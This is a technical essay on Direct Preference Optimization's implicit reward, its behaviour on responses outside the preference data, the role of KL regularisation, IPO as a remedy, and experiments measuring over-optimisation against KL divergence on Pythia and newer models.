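# Implicit rewards on out-of-distribution responses in preference training, and what KL regularisation does about them

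## How DPO defines a reward and where that reward is evaluated

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate network to score answers, then trains the language model to write answers that score well. DPO skips the separate network and fits the language model to the pairs directly. IPO and SLiC do the same with different loss functions, and researchers call this family of methods direct alignment algorithms.

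DPO still defines an implicit reward, a score that anyone can compute for any answer from the trained model's probabilities. This includes out-of-distribution responses, which are so unlike the preference data that the data are a poor guide to their quality. Preference training is also prone to over-optimisation, in which the training objective keeps improving while the answers get worse. The usual protection is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and DPO's derivation begins from an objective that contains this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether the penalty is enough, ending the 2023 paper by asking how over-optimisation would appear in DPO and whether a slight drop in their own dialogue results late in training was an example.

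DPO is still in regular use, mostly as a middle stage of post-training, the fine-tuning that follows a model's initial training on text. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the open Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports a short DPO run between distillation and reinforcement learning. Some recipes omit DPO, such as the one in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which lists only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

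### Preference pairs and the explicit reward model

A preference dataset consists of triples: a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. To learn from them one needs an assumption about how hidden quality produces visible choices, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

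P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have rewards 2 and 1, the annotator picks the better one with probability σ(1), about 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability. Comparisons therefore identify a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that more data of the same kind does not remove this ambiguity. The constant is harmless in itself, but it comes up again below because DPO fixes it in a particular way.

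The next step in RLHF is to train an explicit reward model. Engineers usually take the supervised fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it by ordinary binary classification, minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) averaged over the dataset.

### The KL penalty and its closed-form optimum

Reinforcement learning comes second. Here the language model is a policy, written π, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model from which training starts, held fixed, is the reference policy π_ref. For each prompt the training seeks the policy that maximises

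E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π is an average over the policy's own responses and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

KL divergence is not symmetric. The objective uses the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], which is an average over the policy's samples. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is the average of log(π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)) over the reference policy's samples. Suppose a policy matches its reference except that it puts 1% of its probability on a group of odd answers that has a probability of one in a million under the reference. The reverse KL is then about 0.082, and nearly all of it comes from the odd answers. The forward KL is about 0.010, and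 it comes almost entirely from the 1% of probability that ordinary answers have lost, since the reference almost never produces the odd ones.

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Since the KL term is also an average over π, both terms fit under one expectation, and maximising the objective amounts to minimising

E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β].

Now define Z(x) as the sum, over all possible responses, of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Dividing by Z(x) yields a proper probability distribution:

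π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise equals KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π_r, so π_r is the optimum. This policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. At β = 0.1, raising an answer's reward by 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to other answers by e, about 2.7.

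Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. RLHF therefore approximates the optimal policy with an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which samples answers, scores them and adjusts the policy.

### DPO's loss and the implicit reward

DPO turns the formula round. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

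The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human choice through two policies and no reward model. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training in the place of π_r and minimised the classification loss directly:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

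The expression β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward, written r̂(x, y) from here on. It is positive where training has made an answer more likely than it is under the reference policy, negative where training has made it less likely, and zero before training begins. Gradient steps are largest on pairs where r̂ is higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one.

At a customary β of 0.1, lowering the DPO loss can require large changes in the policy's probabilities. Suppose a prompt has two labelled replies, each with probability 1% under the reference policy, and training moves the preferred reply to 2% and the rejected one to 0.5%. Their implicit rewards are then 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069 and 0.1 × log 0.5 = −0.069. The difference, 0.139, corresponds to a predicted preference of 53%. The odds between the replies have changed fourfold, but the loss has fallen only from 0.693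 to 0.626. To predict a 90% preference at this β, the odds would have to shift from their reference value by a factor of 9 to the power of 10, about 3.5 billion. Such a shift is less extreme than it sounds for replies of several hundred words, because their probabilities are products over all their tokens.

The coefficient β multiplies the KL divergence in the objective, but in the DPO loss it only scales the implicit reward, and no term measures the divergence.

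Rewriting the reward this way loses no generality. If the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, then every reward function is, up to a constant for each prompt, the implicit reward of exactly one policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove this and show that DPO selects the constant for which Z(x) = 1, so that β log Z(x) is zero.

### What it means to query a reward

Accounts of over-optimisation often blame a policy that "queries" its reward on unfamiliar answers. In reinforcement learning, this means that at every step the current policy generates responses (on-policy samples), the reward model scores them, and the scores drive the next update. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe this as continuous querying on unseen samples, some of which may lie outside the data that trained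 the reward model. If the reward model overrates an unusual kind of answer and the policy samples one, the policy learns to produce more of them. The same samples also supply the running estimate of the reverse KL, so the penalty applies to responses the policy actually generates.

Offline DPO does nothing of the sort. Its dataset exists before training starts, and the loss evaluates r̂ on the chosen and rejected responses only. The point is easy to check in code. The implementation that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces takes four inputs for each pair, the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response under the policy and under the reference. It computes the individual implicit rewards of those two responses for logging alone. No step samples from the policy, and so no step measures the reverse KL either. (The 2024 paper also uses "query"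 in a second sense, for a labelled comparison in the dataset. That is a different thing from scoring a fresh sample.)

The values of r̂ on responses outside the preference pairs still affect what the model writes, because by definition π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) for every response, labelled or not. For example, a third reply to the prompt above, which appears in no pair, might have a probability of 0.1% under the reference policy and 0.4% after training. Its implicit reward is then 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139, twice that of the reply the annotator preferred. The loss never evaluated this reply and leaves such responses largely unconstrained, but the model now writes it four times as often. This can happen because all responses share the same network weights, so an update on one pair changes the probabilities of many other texts.

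The common description of a policy searching for flaws in its reward therefore fits offline DPO poorly, because offline DPO involves no search. In RLHF, an inflated score on an unfamiliar answer does damage only once the policy samples that answer or something near it. DPO defines the implicit reward by the policy's own probabilities, so an answer with an inflated reward is already one whose probability has risen relative to the reference model. This is why Rafailov and colleagues (2024) treat the out-of-distribution behaviour of the policy and of its implicit reward as inseparable.

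How closely the labelled pairs match the model's own output depends on where they came from. In the original DPO recipe, both responses are sampled from the reference policy, so the two distributions coincide at the start of training. Where that was impossible, the DPO paper first fine-tuned the reference policy on the preferred answers to narrow the gap. Recent recipes match the two less closely. Lambert reports that Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, so the loss evaluates the implicit reward on other models' text from the first step. Even with matched data, the policy moves away from the fixed pairs during training, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) attributes over-optimisation to this drift towards responses that the data do not cover. The DPO paper includes one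 out-of-distribution test, in which models trained to summarise Reddit posts were given news articles, and DPO outperformed PPO. But that test varied the prompts, so it does not show what happens with unusual responses.

Online and iterative variants of DPO score new responses. Online DPO generates responses from the current model during training and collects new preferences on them, while D2PO uses a reward model to label new responses as training proceeds. These outside judgements cover responses the policy generates, so they can correct mistaken implicit rewards on them. The implicit reward can instead be used to score the new responses, but this has its own risks. Huang and colleagues accept that online feedback mitigates over-optimisation but consider it too costly for many settings. Lambert, reviewing the comparisons so far, puts DPO and its variants slightly behind reinforcement learning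 and mentions training on other models' completions as one suspected reason.

### Three identities

If we set the prompt-dependent constant to zero, we can derive three facts about r̂ in a line or two each. They hold for any policy, trained or not, as long as both divergences are finite.

**Every policy is the KL-regularised optimum of its own implicit reward.** Substituting r̂ into the formula for π_r gives π back, because the exponential of r̂/β is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the reference probabilities cancel, and Z(x) becomes the sum of π over all responses, which is 1. Lambert correctly writes that DPO moves towards the exact solution of the penalised problem at the chosen β, but a policy that writes mostly gibberish is also an exact solution, for the reward that its own probabilities define. Optimality in this sense therefore does not show that r̂ resembles the true reward, and the labels give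 evidence about that only through the pairs.

The mean implicit reward on the policy's own samples is β KL(π ‖ π_ref), by the definition of reverse KL. The KL penalty is the same quantity, so the KL-penalised objective is zero for every policy, however good or bad. The earlier derivation also shows this, because under the implicit reward of π, π attains the maximum of zero and any other policy π′ attains −β KL(π′ ‖ π), which is negative. A researcher who computed the objective from each checkpoint's own implicit reward would get zero throughout training.

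**The mean implicit reward is higher on the policy's samples than on the reference policy's, by β times the sum of the two KL divergences.** On samples from the reference policy, the mean of r̂ is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), because r̂ uses log(π/π_ref), the negative of the log ratio in that divergence. Rafailov and colleagues use this result, without the factor β, to explain why preferred answers often end up with negative implicit rewards when the reference policy has already been fine-tuned on them. Subtracting this mean from the mean on the policy's own samples, β KL(π ‖ π_ref), gives a gap of β[KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)], which is positive whenever the policies differ.

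An example with two possible answers shows that the implicit reward does not measure quality. When asked for the capital of Australia, the reference policy answers "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" half the time. After training with β = 0.1, one policy answers "Canberra" 90% of the time and another answers "Sydney" 90% of the time.

| | 90% Canberra | 90% Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward of "Canberra" | 0.059 | −0.161 |
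| Implicit reward of "Sydney" | −0.161 | 0.059 |
| Mean on the policy's own samples | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Mean on the reference policy's samples | −0.051 | −0.051 |
| Gap between the two means | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| KL-penalised objective | 0 | 0 |
| DPO loss on the pair "Canberra" over "Sydney" | 0.589 | 0.809 |

Only the last row separates the right answer from the wrong one, because it contains a label. Choosing another prompt constant would shift both means and the objective by the same amount for both policies, without changing the gap. So when a DPO-trained model's fresh answers have a higher implicit reward than the reference policy's, the difference measures how far the two policies have moved apart, and it would be just as large if the answers had got worse.

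## A three-response example in which the loss ignores the unseen response

The Canberra and Sydney example allowed only two answers, so any probability one lost went to the other. Real prompts have far more possible answers than labels. Suppose the reference policy answers "Canberra" (y₁) 49% of the time, "Sydney" (y₂) 49% of the time and "Vienna" (y₃), the capital of Austria, the remaining 2%. The preference data for this prompt contain a single comparison, y₁ over y₂, and no annotator saw y₃. The table shows two policies consistent with this comparison, with β = 0.1 and KL divergence in nats (natural-logarithm units).

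| | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Canberra" (y₁) | 0.49 | 0.882 | 0.09 |
| Probability of "Sydney" (y₂) | 0.49 | 0.098 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "Vienna" (y₃) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Ratio of y₁ to y₂ | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Implicit reward of y₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.381 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| Reverse KL from the reference | 0 | 0.36 | 3.23 |

Policy A is what the annotator wanted. Policy B answers "Vienna" nine times out of ten, and its reverse KL is about nine times as large, yet the two policies have the same DPO loss. The reason is visible once the loss is written out. Since the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the loss for this pair simplifies to

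log(1 + (π(y₂)/π(y₁))^β),

and π(y₃) does not appear in it. Any policy of the form (0.9(1 − q), 0.1(1 − q), q) has a loss of 0.589, whatever the value of q below 1. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, make the same point by multiplying the probabilities of both labelled responses by a common factor M, which cancels. Here M is about 0.102, and it turns policy A into policy B.

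*C2-DPO* (2025) notes that the two labelled probabilities can rise together only until they add up to 1, but can fall together to zero. In the example, y₁ and y₂ together can gain at most the two percentage points assigned to "Vienna", but can lose nearly all of their 98. Increasing β does not break the tie between the two policies, which both have a loss of 0.105 at β = 1.

The KL-penalised objective of RLHF would distinguish the two policies if both received the same reward on y₁ and y₂ and a modest one on y₃. "Vienna" alone contributes 0.9 × log 45, or 3.4 nats, to the reverse KL of policy B. This does not establish that PPO is safe from this failure and DPO is not.

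### The theorem that PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, draw a version of that conclusion. Their Theorem 4.1 compares two classes of policies. One contains every policy obtained by fitting a reward model to the preference data and then running PPO to the optimum. The other contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on the same data. According to the theorem, the PPO class is a proper subset of the DPO class, so DPO can reach every policy that PPO can, as well as some that PPO can't.

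Xu and colleagues first prove that all of PPO's solutions minimise the DPO loss. They take a reward that fits the data as well as possible and form its KL-regularised optimum. By DPO's own derivation, that policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, and the two losses have the same minimum. They then show that DPO has extra solutions, using a counterexample with three responses and one comparison, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. The reference policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The DPO loss approaches its lower limit of zero as y₂'s probability goes to zero, so (0.1, 0, 0.9) does as well as (1, 0, 0). PPO cannot produce (0.1, 0, 0.9), because the KL-regularised optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves y₃'s probability at zero.

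This part of the proof requires the reference probability of y₃ to be exactly zero. A policy that gives y₃ positive probability then has an infinite implicit reward there and an infinite reverse KL, and DPO's derivation no longer applies. Such a reference policy would be unusual, because language models compute next-token probabilities with a softmax, whose outputs are always positive apart from rounding. The counterexample also requires y₃ to be missing from the data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO minimiser gives zero probability to a response covered by the data exactly when the reference policy does.

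Changing the zero to 0.02 removes the separation between the two classes. The implicit reward of any policy that minimises the DPO loss has the same loss on the preference pairs, so it is among the best-fitting rewards. Every policy is the KL-regularised optimum of its own implicit reward, so this policy also belongs to the PPO class. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove this equivalence for any preferences, including those that violate the Bradley–Terry model, provided that a best-fitting reward exists. With a single comparison, no finite reward fits best because widening the gap between the two responses' rewards always improves the fit, but the same argument works at any given value of the loss.

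Policy B is the exact KL-regularised optimum, at β = 0.1, for the rewards −0.169, −0.389 and 0.381. These rewards fit the annotator's label exactly as well as policy A's implicit rewards do. If training a reward model produced them, a PPO run that reached the optimum under the full KL penalty would yield a policy that answers "Vienna" 90% of the time.

RLHF still differs from DPO in practice because it fixes the reward before training the policy. Adding a constant to the rewards above gives 0.22 for "Canberra", 0 for "Sydney" and 0.77 for "Vienna". With these scores held fixed, the optimal policy answers "Vienna" 90% of the time at β = 0.1, 32% at β = 0.2 and 7% at β = 0.5. A stronger penalty thus limits the damage from a bad score. DPO has no separate score for a stronger penalty to counteract. The reward model may also not overrate "Vienna" at all. If it gave "Vienna" the same score as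 "Sydney", the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would answer "Vienna" only 0.4% of the time. The scores that reward models actually give unfamiliar answers have to be measured, since they can't be derived from the theorem. Xu and colleagues name the narrow coverage of the preference data as the root cause, and they accept that a reward model can overrate unseen responses too.

### The null-space argument

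In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues extend the three-response problem to datasets of any size. They assign each possible prompt-response pair one coordinate of a vector. They represent a policy by the vector with entries log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and a comparison by the vector with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of these vectors, times β, is the difference in implicit reward that enters the loss. Stacking the comparisons as rows gives a matrix Q, and DPO becomes a logistic regression with Q as its data.

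Q has far more columns than rows, so it has a large null space (the set of vectors u for which Qu = 0). Adding any of these vectors to the policy's log-probabilities changes no comparison, so the loss stays the same. In the example, Q is the single row (1, −1, 0). Moving from policy A to policy B adds (−2.28, −2.28, 3.81) to the log-probabilities, and Q times this vector is zero.

Their Proposition 1 says that a direct alignment loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on out-of-distribution responses if two conditions hold:

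1. The null space of Q contains a nonzero vector whose entries are zero outside the labelled responses.
2. Every prompt has at least one response that does not occur in the data.

The proof starts from a minimum and moves along a vector of the kind in condition 1, in a direction that lowers the probability of at least one labelled response. The probabilities may then no longer add up to 1, so the proof adjusts the probability of the unseen response until they do.

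Condition 2 holds for any realistic dataset. Rafailov and colleagues consider condition 1 harder to satisfy and give conflicting preferences as an example. Suppose one annotator prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and the reference policy assigns them equal probability. The loss is then lowest when the trained policy also gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) does this, and so does (0, 0, 1) if its two zeros are taken as the limit of equal probabilities shrinking to zero.

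Condition 1 is weaker than this suggests. Each row of Q has one +1 and one −1 for the same prompt, so even with a single comparison, the null space contains the vector with 1 at every labelled response to that prompt and 0 elsewhere. The conflicting labels instead give DPO a minimum at a finite ratio. When the labels for a pair all agree, the DPO loss keeps falling as the ratio grows and never reaches its limit, so there is no minimum to start from. If we replace "minima" with "policies of equal loss", the conclusion holds for practically every finite preference dataset.

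The argument assumes that training could set each response's probability separately, which a network's shared weights prevent. The null space also doesn't determine which of the tied policies training reaches. If each of the three answers had its own adjustable score, plain gradient descent from the reference policy would even lower the probability of "Vienna" slightly, to about 1.2% by the time the ratio reached 9. A policy like B therefore has to come from how a network generalises, which experiments can look for.

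### Experiments on small problems

Rafailov and colleagues built a small tree-shaped problem to look for this effect. The policy chooses one of three actions three times in a row, which gives 27 possible sequences. Each sequence stands in for a text, and each action for a token. The policy is a recurrent neural network, so the same weights determine the probability of every sequence. The researchers first fine-tuned it on three example sequences, then trained it on a single comparison between two of those three, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

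All three methods ended up placing substantial probability on sequences that were not in the comparison, mostly on a few of them. The trends were similar at every β across a fifty-fold range, which agrees with the algebra, in which β does not constrain the unseen responses. However, the DPO curves were noisy, three repetitions at β = 0.1 gave varying results, and in one reported run the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. Rafailov and colleagues deliberately used a single comparison to exaggerate the shortage of data, so the experiment is better evidence that the drift can happen in a network than of how large it would be in a language model.

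Xu and colleagues ran a test with eight prompts and eight responses, using small neural networks as the policy and the reward model. Each prompt had one correct response. They generated random preferences consistent with these correct answers, but left many pairs out of the data. DPO raised the probability of some responses that the data did not cover, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated responses outside the data, but PPO still gave them low probability. Xu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's explicit KL penalty.

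The paper presents this test as a validation of Theorem 4.1, but it does not quite fit, because the reference policy gave the response a probability of 0.11 and the theorem's separation does not arise when the reference probability is nonzero. The test does illustrate the practical difference described above, that PPO has a fixed set of scores and a penalty that counteracts the bad ones. The result is a few marked cells in one figure, without an average over repeated runs, so it is hard to say how typical a doubling is.

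Xu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on real text from SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs labelled for helpfulness and safety. When they applied DPO to a model fine-tuned on general instructions, the resulting model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. The figure rose to 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe responses from SafeRLHF, so that the reference policy and the pairs overlapped more. They attribute the gain to the smaller gap between the two distributions, but some of it may come directly from the extra fine-tuning, since training on safe answers should make a model safer with or without DPO.

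Labelling unseen responses is a more direct way to deal with them. Xu and colleagues had the model generate new answers, labelled these with a reward model, ran DPO on them and repeated the cycle. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, close to PPO's 99.6% from the same starting model. Even with this better coverage, the answers remained much less helpful than PPO's.

### Deterministic preferences and IPO

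A ratio of 9 was convenient for the example, but DPO would not stop there. With a single label in favour of y₁, the loss keeps falling as the ratio of y₁ to y₂ grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain why β cannot hold it back. To predict that annotators prefer y₁ with probability p, DPO has to shift the log-odds between the two responses away from their reference value by

log(p/(1 − p)) / β.

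For p = 0.8 the shift is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 1.39 at β = 1, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. For p = 1 the numerator is infinite, so the optimal probability of y₂ is zero at any β.

A few annotators can all agree on a pair even when people in general don't. If 80% of people would prefer y₁, three independent annotators will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a pair with only one label always looks deterministic. RLHF has some protection because, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out, reward models in practice underfit such labels, partly because engineers regularise the models. Their scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still balance them. DPO loses this accidental protection, though early stopping can replace some of it.

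In a test of the argument with three responses, a strict ranking and one label for each of the three pairs, DPO converged to a policy that always gives the top response, at every penalty strength tried. The data covered every response, so this failure is separate from the "Vienna" problem and concerns how far DPO pushes two labelled responses apart.

Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). The problem arises because the log-odds in the formula above are unbounded, so IPO instead maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from the policy that generated the data, minus β times the reverse KL (they write τ for β). A probability cannot exceed 1, so it cannot outweigh the penalty without limit. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a preference that is always for y₁, the optimal probability of y₁ is σ(1/(2β)). This is 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 62% at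 β = 1, whereas DPO's optimum is 100% at both.

On a dataset of pairs, IPO minimises the average of

(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h is the difference between log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) and log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)). DPO always rewards a larger h. IPO's square has a definite target of 1/(2β), and going past it costs as much as falling short by the same amount. The fixed target does appear to help in language models, where Rafailov and colleagues found IPO less prone to over-optimisation than DPO or SLiC.

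The IPO loss still has no term for y₃. If β is 0.228, the target margin is log 9, and policies A and B both have zero IPO loss. This is worse than under DPO in one respect, because the gradient of the IPO loss is also zero at policy B, so further training on the comparison would never correct the policy. In the appendix to their IPO paper, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues find that the loss has infinitely many global minima when the reference policy is uniform over three responses and the data cover only two. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum assumes that the data can include every response the reference policy can produce. Jiang and colleagues note that IPO controls the ratio between two responses but does not keep either one close to its reference probability.

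One of the IPO experiments is difficult to use as a test of an unseen response. The stated dataset contains y_a over y_b and y_b over y_a, and a third response, y_c, appears in no comparison, but the discussion concerns a response that never wins. According to the paper, DPO ignores the reference policy in this case, and IPO gradually lowers the probability of the unobserved response as β changes. Neither result should follow from two opposite labels, which cancel when the reference policy is uniform, and neither loss directly affects the score of y_c. The most likely explanation seems to be a misprint in the dataset.

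*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the missing constraint to a simplification in DPO's regulariser. It shows that the complete regulariser would hold π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) at one constant for all unobserved responses and tie the labelled responses to that baseline. Policy B could then no longer scale "Canberra" and "Sydney" down by an arbitrary factor and move the freed probability to "Vienna". But the complete regulariser sums over every response that the data-generating policy might produce, which is too many to compute for a language model, so the paper's proposed method uses an approximation.

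## The Pythia summarisation runs, which measured over-optimisation against KL

The null-space argument shows that preference pairs do not rule out bad policies, but it does not show how often training a real language model produces one. In the same 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained dozens of summarisation models and tracked their quality as they moved away from the reference policy.

The runs used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models. The data were 92,000 pairs of summaries from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts. Each model first had supervised fine-tuning on summarisation, which produced the reference policy, and then one epoch (a single pass over the pairs) of DPO, IPO or SLiC. SLiC's loss is max(0, 1 − βh), where h is the same difference of log-ratios as in IPO's loss, so increasing h beyond 1/β does not reduce the loss further.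 Testing seven values of β for each size and loss gave 63 combinations.

The researchers scored each model by having it summarise 256 held-out posts and asking GPT-4 Turbo whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset. They estimated the reverse KL on the same posts, at four evenly spaced checkpoints during the epoch and again at its end. A win rate on 256 posts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the pattern across runs is much better evidence than any single run.

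### Win rates rise, then fall

Under all three losses, the win rate rises and then falls as the policy's KL from the reference grows. Most runs with a small β did best within the first quarter of the epoch. That quarter is about 180 updates at the batch size of 128, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

At the same β, the 1B model reached a much higher KL than the larger models, and its win rate was lower and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the resources to test larger models, so the runs do not show whether over-optimisation keeps decreasing with model size.

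IPO also ended at a lower KL than DPO and SLiC for the same β, partly because its loss sets a fixed target for h that is smaller than the margin DPO pushes towards. The flatter hump is better evidence for IPO, because it comes from comparing win rates across KL values.

IPO's greater stability has not made it the better method overall. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct by the developers of another method, SimPO. IPO scored 35.6% and DPO 40.3% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's own, with a correction for length. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, IPO was slightly ahead, with 8.3 to DPO's 8.0. On a 7B Mistral model, DPO again scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and IPO on MT-Bench.

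### The fitted curve

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found for RLHF:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here a and b are positive fitted constants. (The paper calls them α and β, but that β is not the penalty coefficient.) Since R is zero at d = 0, the formula suits a gain over the starting model better than a raw win rate. The square root makes sense because, for small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves roughly like a distance.

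To find the peak, differentiate:

R′(d) = a − b − b log d.

The first derivative is zero where log d = a/b − 1. The second derivative, −b/d, is negative, so this is a maximum, where the gain is b times d. The gain returns to zero at log d = a/b, where d is e times as large as at the peak and the KL is e², or about 7.4, times as large. For example, if a model did best at a KL of 25, then under the formula it would return to its starting quality at a KL of about 185.

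This formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, such as d(p − qd), fitted about as well as the formula did. That quadratic returns to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the peak KL, so the two formulas give considerably different values well past the peak. The runs therefore support a rise and fall in the square root of KL, but they provide little evidence for the logarithm. They also don't establish a scaling law that predicts new runs, since Rafailov and colleagues report how well the curve fits the models they trained, not how well it forecasts a model left out of the fit.

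### Length, accuracy and loss

Park and colleagues had found that, after a certain point, DPO-trained models write longer and longer answers without getting better, so length might explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by adding Park's length penalty to DPO on the 2.8B model, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased. The penalty changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, and may even have made over-optimisation worse.

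They also tested how well the length of a generated summary predicts its log-ratio, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model than in the larger two, and more at small KL budgets than at large ones. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features of the data. If so, a tight KL constraint does not prevent length exploitation, because a policy can lengthen its answers while staying fairly close to the reference.

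The usual training statistics did not show the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy with which the implicit reward ranked held-out pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within each model size. The loss was no better than the accuracy as an indicator of win rate.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained with many combinations of β and learning rate. The rank correlation between low validation loss and good results was 0.18 on chat benchmarks and 0.10 on fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning. For the 0.6B model, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat results. Comparing only runs with the same β did not help much, because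 the correlation then ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

### Replications on newer models

Rafailov and colleagues also saw the hump with DPO and SLiC on Gemma 2 2B, using Anthropic's dialogue data. The closest later replication is *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama 3.2 3B on TL;DR for two epochs. At β = 0.01, most of the methods it tested, including DPO, peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined as the KL rose. The exception was χPO, which adds a stronger divergence penalty.

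In the Pythia runs, people labelled the TL;DR training pairs but GPT-4 judged the results, so a model's win rate could have fallen because it learned human preferences that GPT-4 does not share. Nguyen and colleagues instead used a single "golden" reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. Performance still declined, so a mismatch between annotators and judge can't be the whole explanation.

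The point at which over-optimisation begins varies a lot between experiments, so the quarter of an epoch found in one set of runs is not a general rule for when to stop training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions with AI-labelled answers, rose for the first few epochs and then dropped for every base model tested (versions of Llama, Zephyr and Mistral). *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct over-optimised on TL;DR at two epochs and beyond. That experiment trained only small matrices added to the model (a technique called LoRA), which may have slowed the drift.

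### What a correlation with KL can establish

The DPO loss contains no KL term, yet β clearly affected how far the Pythia models moved. Since the researchers chose β themselves and kept the other settings fixed, this is a causal effect. Nguyen and colleagues explain how it can arise. Near the start of training, when h is small, the DPO loss for a pair is approximately

log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8.

The middle term pushes h up and the last term pulls it back, more strongly when β is large. If the responses came from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term would match that of the reverse KL, up to a constant. Responses in a fixed dataset don't come from the current policy, and the match gets worse as the policy moves away.

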